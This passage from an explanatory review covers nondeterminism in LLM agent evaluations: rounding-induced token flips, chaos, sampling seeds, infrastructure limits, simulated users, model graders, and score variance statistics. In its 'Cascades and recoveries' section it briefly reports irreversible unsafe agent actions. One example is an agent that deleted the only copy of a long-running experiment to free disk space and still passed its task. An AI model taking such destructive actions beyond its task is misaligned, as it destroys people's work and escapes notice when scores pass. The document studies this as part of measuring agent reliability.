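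A better test is to change the flip rate and see whether divergence changes as predicted. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to have wider margins, which reduced token flips by 35% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Before the training, 53.8% of texts diverged. With 35% fewer flips, the formula predicts 39.5%, and they measured 38.1%. This test works even if h varies, as long as the training reduces it by about the same proportion everywhere.

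Precision and software also affect h. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) tested speculative decoding in FP16 and found that only 6% of outputs diverged within 100 tokens, equivalent to an h of about 0.0006. It tested several ways of guessing tokens, and a prompt that diverged did so at the same position and to the same new token with all of them. For a fixed pair of methods, then, h describes how often flips occur across many texts, and it can be misleading to think of it as a coin toss at each token. Repeating one prompt won't necessarily produce a new flip unless something such as the server's batch changes the rounding.

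When h varies from task to task, the constant-h model greatly underestimates how many pairs of long runs stay identical. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark have an h of 0.0002 and the other half 0.0018. The average is still 0.001, but after 10,000 tokens about 6.8% of pairs remain identical, some 1,500 times as many as the constant-h model predicts. Almost all of these pairs come from the half with few near-ties. The formula is fine for roughly estimating when a typical pair splits, but an evaluator who wants to know how many long runs will match exactly has to measure it.

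### After the first changed token

A changed token is a far bigger disturbance than the rounding error that caused it. Jaca and colleagues generated groups of texts from slightly altered copies of the same prompt and measured the distance between the hidden states of each pair. In about 90% of pairs, the texts were identical at first and the distance stayed small or shrank. Then one token differed, and the distance rose sharply and then levelled off.

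Once a word has changed, the size and source of the original error matter little. Any evidence about how one changed word affects a run therefore also applies to rounding, even if something else changed the word in that study.

Two texts that have diverged can partly converge again. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, two thirds of the diverged texts later shared a run of eight tokens with the original, and the rest stayed apart. Eight matching tokens might be the start of full convergence or just a common phrase. Even while the texts match, the earlier difference remains in the context and can change which token is chosen at a later near-tie.

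### Is this chaos?

People often call a system chaotic when small causes have large effects, but the mathematical meaning is narrower. Take two copies of a system that start a tiny distance d₀ apart. In a chaotic system, the distance after t steps grows on average as

d(t) ≈ d₀ e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. More exactly, λ is the long-run average of (1/t) ln(d(t)/d₀), for starting distances so small that the copies stay close throughout. A negative exponent means that nearby copies converge. A chaotic system must also stay within bounds, so something that simply explodes doesn't count. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this kind of sensitivity in a simple model of convection in 1963.

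The distinction determines how much extra precision helps. If errors grow exponentially at a rate λ of 0.1 per token, an error of 10⁻⁶ grows to 1 after about 138 tokens, and an error a thousand times smaller takes only 69 tokens longer. If runs instead split at near-ties, errors a thousand times smaller can flip only about a thousandth as many tokens, so runs should stay identical roughly a thousand times as long.

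The evidence so far fits near-ties better. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, switching from BF16 to FP32 cut the share of diverging answers from nearly all to a few percent. (FP32 is about 65,000 times finer, so strict proportionality would leave almost no divergence at all. The near-tie account isn't exact either.)

Jaca and colleagues tried to estimate λ by fitting an exponential curve to the distance between each pair of texts, up to the point where the distance levelled off. The fits were generally poor because most of the separation came in a single jump. Growth was smoother when they compared whole sentences, but they attributed this to averaging over many tokens. They recommend measuring the time to the first different token instead of fitting a curve. They still conclude that the model works near the edge of chaos, citing its sensitivity, the bounded distances and complex patterns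 in its hidden states. All their results on diverging texts come from one small model.

Other claims of chaos concern changes between layers. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, calculated a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" across the layers of one model and concluded that language models are chaotic systems. Islam and colleagues' chaotic regime is also a property of a single forward pass. But a pass ends after a fixed number of layers, while a Lyapunov exponent is a long-run rate, so neither result shows that texts separate exponentially as they get longer. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a November 2026 review, still lists among its open problems an exponent that nobody has measured for language models.

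A modified language model can be chaotic in the strict sense. Ordinary software feeds one chosen token back into the model, but some newer methods feed back a blend of all candidate tokens, weighted by probability. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied such a loop in models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the temperature and on a vector added inside the network, the loop either repeated the same text or behaved chaotically, with a positive Lyapunov exponent.

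Jones also reran loops on the smallest model in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how requests were grouped into batches. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. So even very high precision doesn't keep chaotic runs from diverging for long. But as the temperature approaches 0, the loop reduces to choosing the top token, and small differences disappear except near ties. Jones says that ordinary sampled generation is a different system.

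A closer match comes from physics, where a system with discrete states can be immune to infinitely small changes and still react unpredictably to finite ones, as *Chaos in a simple cellular automata model of a uniform society* explains. *Stable chaos* (2009) examines irregular behaviour in systems whose Lyapunov exponent is negative. A model at temperature 0 looks similar, since most tiny errors have no effect on its text but a few replace a whole token. This comparison is only an analogy and doesn't rest on measurements. "Chaotic" is fair as a loose word for sensitivity, but nobody has shown that errors in ordinary text generation have the steady exponential growth that the strict sense requires.

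### From different words to different actions

A tool call can cancel a difference in wording or greatly enlarge it. On the login bug, one run might write "I'll open the login file" and another "Let me look at the login file". If they request the same file, the scaffold returns the same text to both. Their contexts still differ by a few words, but both runs have the same information about the bug.

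In the earlier example, where one run reads the login file and the other searches the whole project, one changed token puts hundreds or thousands of different tokens into their contexts. A small change in a tool's arguments can do the same, because a search for "passwd" may return a completely different list from a search for "password".

If an agent edits a file, the difference between runs spreads from its context to the project. Its later tool calls act on the changed project, so two runs that send the same command can get different results.

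Two runs can converge again after they diverge. The run that searched might find the login file, open it and make the same repair as the other run. The project files are then identical and the tests give the same score, even though the contexts still differ. This is most likely when the early steps only read information and the task has one obvious solution. A scaffold that summarises old messages might also remove a difference in wording, or preserve it in the summary.

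Some actions prevent two diverged runs from fully returning to the same state. An agent that has sent an email can't take it back by restoring its own files, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about any effect on services outside the agent's control.

### Cascades and recoveries

The best available evidence on whether runs rejoin after diverging comes from studies of agents' mistakes, which didn't start from rounding errors. Their figures probably overstate the damage that a typical rounding difference does, because most words changed by rounding aren't mistakes.

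*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs. In the two largest groups of tasks, every step was labelled correct or incorrect.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Runs that solved the task despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

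Agents make a wrong step far more often after a wrong step than after a correct one. The first mistake may cause the next, but a weak agent on a hard task would also make many mistakes in a row even if none caused another, and the percentages are consistent with both explanations. They also imply that most streaks of wrong steps are short. If only the previous step matters, the average streak lasts 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. But a correct step doesn't necessarily repair earlier damage, and only 30.5% of all runs with at least one mistake went on to solve the task.

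Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between software and computer-use tasks to feedback. The software agents often failed to notice their own mistakes, but a failing test or an error message exposed the problem and a passing test confirmed the repair. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback to help them fix it. If that explanation is right, two runs of a coding task with good tests should be more likely to reach the same outcome than two runs of a task with little feedback.

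Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found more recovery by counting individual errors. Of 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks, agents corrected 725 without help, either by undoing the step or by finding another valid way forward. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the longest took 78. The two studies are compatible, because an agent can correct one error and still fail the task. When agents corrected every error in a run, they completed the task 60.0% of the time, compared with 20.6% when they corrected none and 18.0% when they corrected only some. (Easier tasks may account for part of that difference.)

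*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error usually came early but its symptoms appeared much later. Two runs may therefore look alike for many steps after they first differ, even when that difference eventually changes their scores.

Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, come closest to testing for chaos in agents. They tracked how far the task state implied by an agent's actions was from the true state over time. The errors came in clusters and stayed within bounds, a pattern Song and Cai call "weak chaos". In a puzzle where each step relied directly on at most one earlier result, an exponential curve fitted the growth of differences best. With longer chains of dependence, a power law, which grows more slowly in the long run, usually fitted better. In simulated household tasks, agents abandoned wrong beliefs quickly but often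 abandoned correct ones too.

Rahman and colleagues also found 65 unsafe actions in their collection. Three quarters of them were irreversible, and some occurred in runs that passed. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room, and still solved its task.

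## Sampling, tools and machines as further sources of divergence

In most evaluations, something else separates two runs before rounding can. Evaluators usually sample tokens at random, and the tools, websites and machines around the agent vary too. Repeating runs averages out the influences that raise or lower scores by chance, but not those that shift every run in the same direction.

### What a seed fixes

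Computers sample tokens with a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a starting number (the seed) into a long list of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same list. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes two common ways of turning these numbers into tokens.

The simpler sampling method lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws one random number in that range and picks the token whose interval contains it. An example in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) has four tokens with probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Their intervals end at 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 1, so a draw of 0.599 gives the third token. Two samplers with the same seed keep picking the same tokens as long as their probabilities match and they use the draws in the same order.

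Both conditions can fail. If rounding lowers the third token's probability to 0.298, its interval ends at 0.598, and the same draw now selects the fourth token. The draws can also become misaligned with the tokens. In *Gumbel Substitution*, Fanucci and El Hassani (2026) needed many independent machines to share the same draws. Their early software tracked its place in the list by counting calls to the sampler. When a server ran short of memory and interrupted a request, the count restarted, so later tokens got the wrong draws.

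The other way of drawing, the Gumbel-max method, adds a random amount to every logit and takes the token with the highest total:

token = argmaxᵢ (zᵢ + T gᵢ), where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each token in the vocabulary. This method selects each token with exactly the probability given by the temperature formula. With a fixed seed, the gᵢ stay the same, so rounding can change the chosen token only when the two highest totals are nearly tied, as with the plain logits at temperature 0.

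With intervals, the boundary of a likely token depends on the probabilities of all the tokens listed before it, so tiny errors in the probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens add up. Fanucci and El Hassani compared intervals with Gumbel-max on a 9-billion-parameter model, counting only positions where no token had a probability close to 1. With the same random draws and the final logits computed in BF16, two set-ups produced different tokens at 3.7% of these positions with intervals and 1.6% with Gumbel-max. With the final logits in FP32, the figures were 2.2% and 0.9%.

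### Why sampling usually splits runs first

Two runs with different seeds pick the same token with probability Σ pᵢ². In the login example, where "read", "search" and "run" have probabilities of about 51%, 46% and 3%, this is 48%, so the runs diverge at this token slightly more than half the time. With a shared seed, the rounding error considered earlier would make them diverge here about one time in 40.

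*DiFR* measures both effects at temperature 1. The experiment passed generated texts back through the model and checked whether the model would pick the same token at each position, given the same preceding text. With the same seed, two models of 8 billion parameters each reproduced about 99% of tokens, even on a different type of GPU. With a different seed, they reproduced only 79% and 76%. A mixture-of-experts model reproduced 85% with a different seed and from 95% to almost 100% with the same seed, depending on the hardware and software.

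At these rates, the constant-h formula gives an average split after about four to seven tokens for runs with different seeds, and after roughly a hundred for runs of the smaller models with a shared seed. Both are very early in an agent run of tens of thousands of tokens. A shared seed might preserve most of the first message but not much after it. In an ordinary evaluation with fresh seeds, rounding has little effect on where the runs first split.

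### Scatter and shift

The luck of sampling evens out over many runs, which makes it fairly easy to deal with. The score of one evaluation pass can be written as

S = μ + b + e

where μ is the expected score under the intended conditions, b is a shift shared by every pass in a particular set-up, and e is scatter, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. After averaging m independent passes, the typical (root-mean-square) error is √(b² + σ²/m).

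Agent X from the earlier example had an expected score of 60 and a standard deviation of 2.2. If a laboratory's machines lower the agent's expected score by 6 points, the typical error is 6.4 points after one pass and 6.0 after 25, so the extra passes mostly make the laboratory more confident in a wrong score.

Random events can also shift an agent's expected score if they affect results in only one direction. A crash can turn a success into a failure but hardly ever the reverse. If 5% of agent X's runs crash at random, its expected score falls by 3 points, and repeating the test does not correct this.

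### Memory and processors

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks, such as compiling old software or training a small model, that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported how much the score depends on those amounts.

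Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing from errors mostly unrelated to the model. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Container software has two memory settings, the amount it reserves and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed that amount temporarily.

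Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount to 3 times as much | 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| 3 times as much to unlimited | 2.1% to 0.5% | Up almost 4 points |
| Whole range | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

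Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity prevented crashes but didn't clearly raise the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, more than 2 points of the gain would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the rest to agents using the extra memory for approaches that were impossible before, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

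One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under a tight memory limit, the container runs out before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Because the limit affects some AI models more than others, it can change how they compare as well as their individual scores.

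The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs from real software projects. Scores on 227 problems, each run ten times, rose by 1.54 points when agents had five times the memory. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the memory and time limits together raised Terminal-Bench 2 scores by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a handful of tasks. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

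### Time limits and clocks

Time limits produced even larger shifts. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that over half of all failed runs on a later version of Terminal-Bench had run out of time. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. When they gave some agents up to 32 times as long, most of that gap closed, which suggests that it mostly reflected speed rather than ability. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

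Some time limits matter less. In the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit. Those runs averaged 20.7, compared with 33.2 for the rest. If they had scored as well as the others, the overall average would have risen by only about half a point.

Some tasks have time limits. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of a countdown link that disappears before the agent clicks it. It proposes measuring slack, the time the agent had to spare, in turns rather than seconds. If the link stays up for R turns and the agent acts on turn r, the slack is (R − r + 1)/R, so acting on the second of five turns gives 0.8. Faster hardware doesn't change this number, but it can change whether an agent meets a deadline in seconds. *ARE* (2025), a platform for simulated agent tasks, has a mode that counts every action as one second regardless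 of how long the model took. Scores on timed tasks rose in this mode, most for reasoning models.

A server that is always slow shifts scores against slow models. If its speed varies from hour to hour, it adds scatter, but an evaluator who runs every pass on the same busy afternoon gets a shift and has no way to notice. Anthropic's engineers had the impression that pass rates varied with the time of day, though they hadn't measured it. They suggest spreading runs over different times of day and several days.

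### Networks and packages

The effect of network failures depends partly on how evaluators count them. Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of the original runs because of infrastructure problems such as provider interruptions, failed logins and crashed sandboxes. Discarding such runs is fairer than counting them as failures, which lowers the score, but it can still bias the score if some kinds of run are interrupted more often than others. Long runs, for example, have more chances to hit an outage. If an agent's long attempts also tend to fail, discarding interrupted runs makes the agent look better than it is.

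Other network failures are permanent. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a task in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, whose tests rely on a web address that now refuses access. Because the same problem affects every run, it adds no variation between runs.

Changes in software packages work in a similar way. *Yesterday's Code, Today's Dependencies* (2026) kept the PHP projects and PHP version fixed and varied only the method for choosing supporting package versions. Pass rates on PHP 7.4 moved by 7.1 points. On PHP 8.3, the two sets of candidate benchmark tasks overlapped by only 58.5%, so two teams following the same recipe with different packages could build substantially different benchmarks. All runs that use the same installed packages share this shift, but it can change from one month's evaluation to the next if the set-up downloads the newest versions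 each time.

### How Terminal-Bench's maintainers responded

In May 2026, the benchmark's maintainers released version 2.1, which fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), nine had external dependencies that had changed since the benchmark was built, and eight had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Other tasks had instructions that didn't match their tests. (Buchanan, who led the revision, and colleagues count 12 tasks with changed dependencies and 16 with mismatched instructions, and some tasks had more than one defect.)

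Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, although the two weakest agents scored lower. The ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.958 and no agent moving more than three places. Version 2.0 had therefore ranked the agents roughly correctly but given most of them scores that were too low.

The largest corrections came from tests that rejected valid solutions. On a task that asks for a single program in both C and Python, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the correction. Repeating version 2.0 a hundred times would still have given a pass rate of about 5%. Other errors let wrong solutions pass. In a typesetting task, a broken build had left the grader without a correct answer to compare against, and the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

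Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench dealt with resources more thoroughly. Its maintainers report using Anthropic's method of running the tasks with plenty of headroom and then choosing a setting that doesn't affect the final results. They also gave every task a time limit of eight hours, fixed 19 tasks, and removed eight, including some that every recent model solved every time. The leading models now rarely run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

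Generous limits make it clearer what the score measures, but they don't make the benchmark neutral, since an agent that works well with little memory no longer gets credit for it. The version number now also shows how a change affects old results. If the first digit changes, evaluators must rerun the agents. If the second changes, they can regrade saved runs, and if the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

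### Websites that keep changing

Regrading saved runs is risky when the answers depend on the live web. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products or planning trips. A language model grades the results, partly by checking claims against the current versions of the web pages the agent cites. When the researchers repeatedly graded one fixed set of outputs, the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Prices and availability on the cited pages had changed over that time.

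Three agents that did the tasks twice, 30 days apart, and were graded promptly each time showed no systematic decline. For this benchmark at least, the shift comes from the delay between doing a task and grading it, so evaluators can avoid most of the shift by grading straight away.

Live websites also make results vary between runs. *PersonaTrail* (2026) repeated its tests on live sites three times at temperature 0, with two models and four methods, and the standard deviation never exceeded 1.4 points. The paper attributes this variation mainly to changes on the web, but server batching could account for some of it. Evaluators in different countries may also see different content on the same site. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists geographic location, time of day and temporary changes on a site's servers among the factors that make runs hard to compare.

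### Simulated users

Some benchmarks test customer-service agents by having a second language model play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer, running three passes with each customer.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three passes |
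|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 points |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 points |

The last column shows scatter, which more passes would average out. The gap of almost 9 points between the two Claude models is mostly a systematic shift. More passes would measure it more precisely, but we still wouldn't know which simulated customer is closer to a real one.

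Seshadri and colleagues recruited people to play the customer on 18 of the tasks. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five times with a simulated customer. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Chance could explain part of this, because with just five runs per task, some tasks end up in the hardest group through chance failures and others end up in easier groups through chance successes. But chance seems unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points on the hardest tasks.

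*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested a newer agent, GPT-5.5, on 375 tasks with seven simulated users and found an even larger spread, with average scores ranging from 64.4% to 79.6%. The simulated users' most common fault was giving information before the agent had asked for it. This barely affected the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful runs. The choice of simulated user would therefore also affect an evaluation of how the agent behaves.

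The problem is worse in some benchmarks than in others. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the simulated user made an error serious enough to prevent success in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline ones. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the same family, found such errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), scores had a standard deviation of just 2.2 points across the models simulating the user. Evaluators could check their own benchmark by running it with two or three different user models.

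### Model graders

Language models used as graders can give different verdicts on the same answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the grader's most common verdict on that question. The paired answers were deliberately close in quality, so this rate is closer to a worst case than a typical one. The majority verdict needed 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the majority over all 50.

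Much of this scatter disappears in a benchmark's overall score. Huang and colleagues graded one agent's work on all 77 tasks five times, and the totals ranged only from 85.52% to 86.26%.

A consistent grader can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the small model LLaMA-3-8B had an exact consistency of 97.3% over three gradings of the same answers, but its mathematics scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with human ratings. Qwen2.5-7B was less consistent, at 92.3%, yet its mathematics scores had a correlation of 0.51.

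Changing the grader can also change the result of a safety evaluation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that different models gave contrasting safety judgments on the same input. Two laboratories using different graders could therefore report different rates of bad behaviour from identical trajectories. A laboratory can detect this effect without rerunning the agent by grading a sample of the same runs with a second model and having people check the cases where the two models disagree.

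## How far results spread when the same evaluation is repeated

Researchers can measure the combined effect of rounding, sampling and the environment by running a benchmark several times without changing anything. On a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, the scores of repeated runs typically have a standard deviation of one to two percentage points. This spread is as large as some of the improvements that papers report, and is about what chance would produce if each uncertain task were an independent coin toss.

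### Ten passes on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified 120 times. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding), and Devstral-2 (Mistral's larger coding model). Each model worked in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, which gave six agents. Each agent completed ten passes at the temperature its model's developers recommend and ten at temperature 0. The resulting 60,000 runs averaged about 31 tool calls each.

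The table gives each agent's average score and the standard deviation over its ten passes.

| Agent | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
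| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setting. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average, so these gaps are unsurprising given the table. But a developer who ran one pass before a change and one after it could easily see a two-point gain even if the change had no effect.

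Temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread for any of the six agents, and for four of them the spread was larger. This is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores noisier, because ten passes estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter, and chance alone would produce an overall difference this large roughly one time in six. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. An evaluator who chooses it for repeatability may therefore measure a much weaker agent without reducing the noise.

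The runs at temperature 0 did stay identical for longer. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first divergence came at token 5 with sampling and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were 9 and 32. All four medians fall within the first 1% of the trajectory. In the constant-h model, a median of 56 means about 1.2% of tokens flip, which is close to the rates in Khan and R's science questions.

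In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to make Django's Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages, work with Python's standard way of looping. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to "search" for the class and the other with a plan to "check" the source code. The first run then searched a single file, while the second searched a whole directory. The first run found the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second run read more of the code and solved the task. Rounding could also have changed later tokens, so the different word at token 94 may not have decided the outcome by itself.

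### Retries and consistency

If an agent solves a task on some runs and not on others, its success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. When an agent has solved a task in c of m runs, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Evaluators calculate these for each task and then average over the benchmark. Suppose an agent fixes the login bug in 5 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of those runs. Only one choice consists entirely of failures and only one entirely of successes, so pass@5 is 99.6% and pass^5 is 0.4%.

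DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved an average of 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Devstral-2 with nano-agent was steadier, at 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

These measures can't be worked out from the average score. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

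Pass@1 can also rise because a model becomes more consistent, rather than because it gains new abilities. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Training raised the average pass rate by 4 to 15 points in all five business areas. The difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20. Training had mostly made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already solve occasionally.

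### Coin tosses are enough

How much should a score vary if every run is independent? Take N fixed tasks, and let pᵢ be the agent's chance of solving task i. One run on that task scores 1 or 0, with a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variances of independent runs add up, and averaging over N tasks divides their sum by N², so the variance of one pass is

Var(S) = (1/N²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = [mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / N

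A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to a variance of 0.015², or 0.000225. Multiplying by 500 gives a mean pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) of 0.1125, where pᵢ is the agent's chance of passing task i. The maximum is 0.25, which occurs when the agent has an even chance on every task. An agent would reach 0.1125 if it had an even chance on 45% of the tasks and was certain to pass or fail each of the others, so the measured spread doesn't require anything unusual.

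A more demanding check is to predict the spread from the average score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that one family of curves describes fairly well how the chance of success, pᵢ, varies across a benchmark's questions. With those curves, the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is half of μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average score. For a score of 34.4%, that gives 0.113 and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is what the KTH researchers measured for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym. Over all 12 of their settings, the predicted root-mean-square standard deviation is 1.39 points, compared with a measured 1.37. The prediction is less accurate for single settings, but overall, independent luck on each task explains the spread well.

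Some disturbances affect many tasks in the same pass, such as a server that is slow for an afternoon. Results on different tasks then rise and fall together, and the variance of a pass gains an extra term:

Var(S) ≈ [mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / N + s²

where s is the standard deviation of the shared shift. If s is 1 point, the total standard deviation on 500 tasks rises from 1.5 to 1.8. Adding tasks shrinks the first term but not the second.

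An evaluator can look for this excess by calculating the coin-toss part from the task-level results and checking whether the overall scores vary more than that. Overall scores alone give a poor estimate of the noise. When Wang simulated five passes over 100 questions, the estimate based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the one based on task-level results. Even with the 120 passes at KTH, a shared shift of half a point could easily go undetected.

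*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) makes this comparison for a small coding agent built on the model Gemma 4 E4B. The agent attempted 128 tasks four times each in one session and again in another. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so all the noise came from the other 35. Their results imply a standard deviation of 1.01 points per session. Assuming the same chance of success for all of a session's 512 runs would give 1.75, which is too high because most tasks had the same outcome every time. The two sessions differed by 1.17 points, well within the expected range, though with only two sessions, a shift shared by all the runs in a session would be detectable only if it were large.

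### The choice of tasks

So far the tasks have been fixed. Most people want to know how good an agent is at a kind of work, though, and a benchmark is only a sample of that work. A different set of tasks would give a different score even if the agent behaved identically every time. With m runs on each of N tasks drawn at random, the variance of the average is

Var = σ_b² / N + σ_w² / (Nm)

where σ_b² is the variance of the success chances between tasks and σ_w² is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the run-to-run variance within them. The two add up to μ(1 − μ). For a score of 34.4%, Wang's rule splits the total evenly, so a single pass on 500 tasks has 1.5 points of error from run-to-run luck and another 1.5 from the choice of tasks, or 2.1 points altogether. Repeating the benchmark reduces only the first part.

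Evaluators who count repeated runs as if they were new tasks will be far too confident. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, while treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5. For a fixed number of runs, adding tasks is therefore better than adding repeats, as long as more tasks are available.

The choice of tasks adds the most uncertainty to scores on small agent benchmarks. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's published confidence intervals for including only run-to-run noise. If an agent scores 65% over five passes of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and two thirds of the variance lies between tasks, the standard error is 1.3 points from run-to-run noise alone and 4.3 points with the choice of tasks included.

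Comparing two agents on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Wang found that on many benchmarks, with one run per task, the standard error of the difference between two agents is about √(μ(1 − μ)/N) for a score of μ on N tasks, or 5 points for a score of 65% on 89 tasks. A gap between two single passes would then have to reach about 10 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. More passes lower that threshold only until most of the remaining error comes from the choice of tasks. Agents a point or two apart on a benchmark of this size are best treated as tied.

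A real difference on one set of tasks may not carry over to others. Nguyen tested a modified agent that succeeded in 118 of 512 runs, compared with 97 for the original, a gap nearly three times its run-to-run standard deviation. Rerunning the same tasks would very probably show a gain again. But tasks from the same software project tend to succeed or fail together, and the three most improved projects gained the equivalent of 4.25 solved tasks, compared with a net gain of 5.25 across all 19 projects. A gain concentrated in so few projects can arise by chance. A test that treated projects as the units gave a p-value of 0.04, above the 0.025 threshold Nguyen had set in advance.

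### Intraclass correlation

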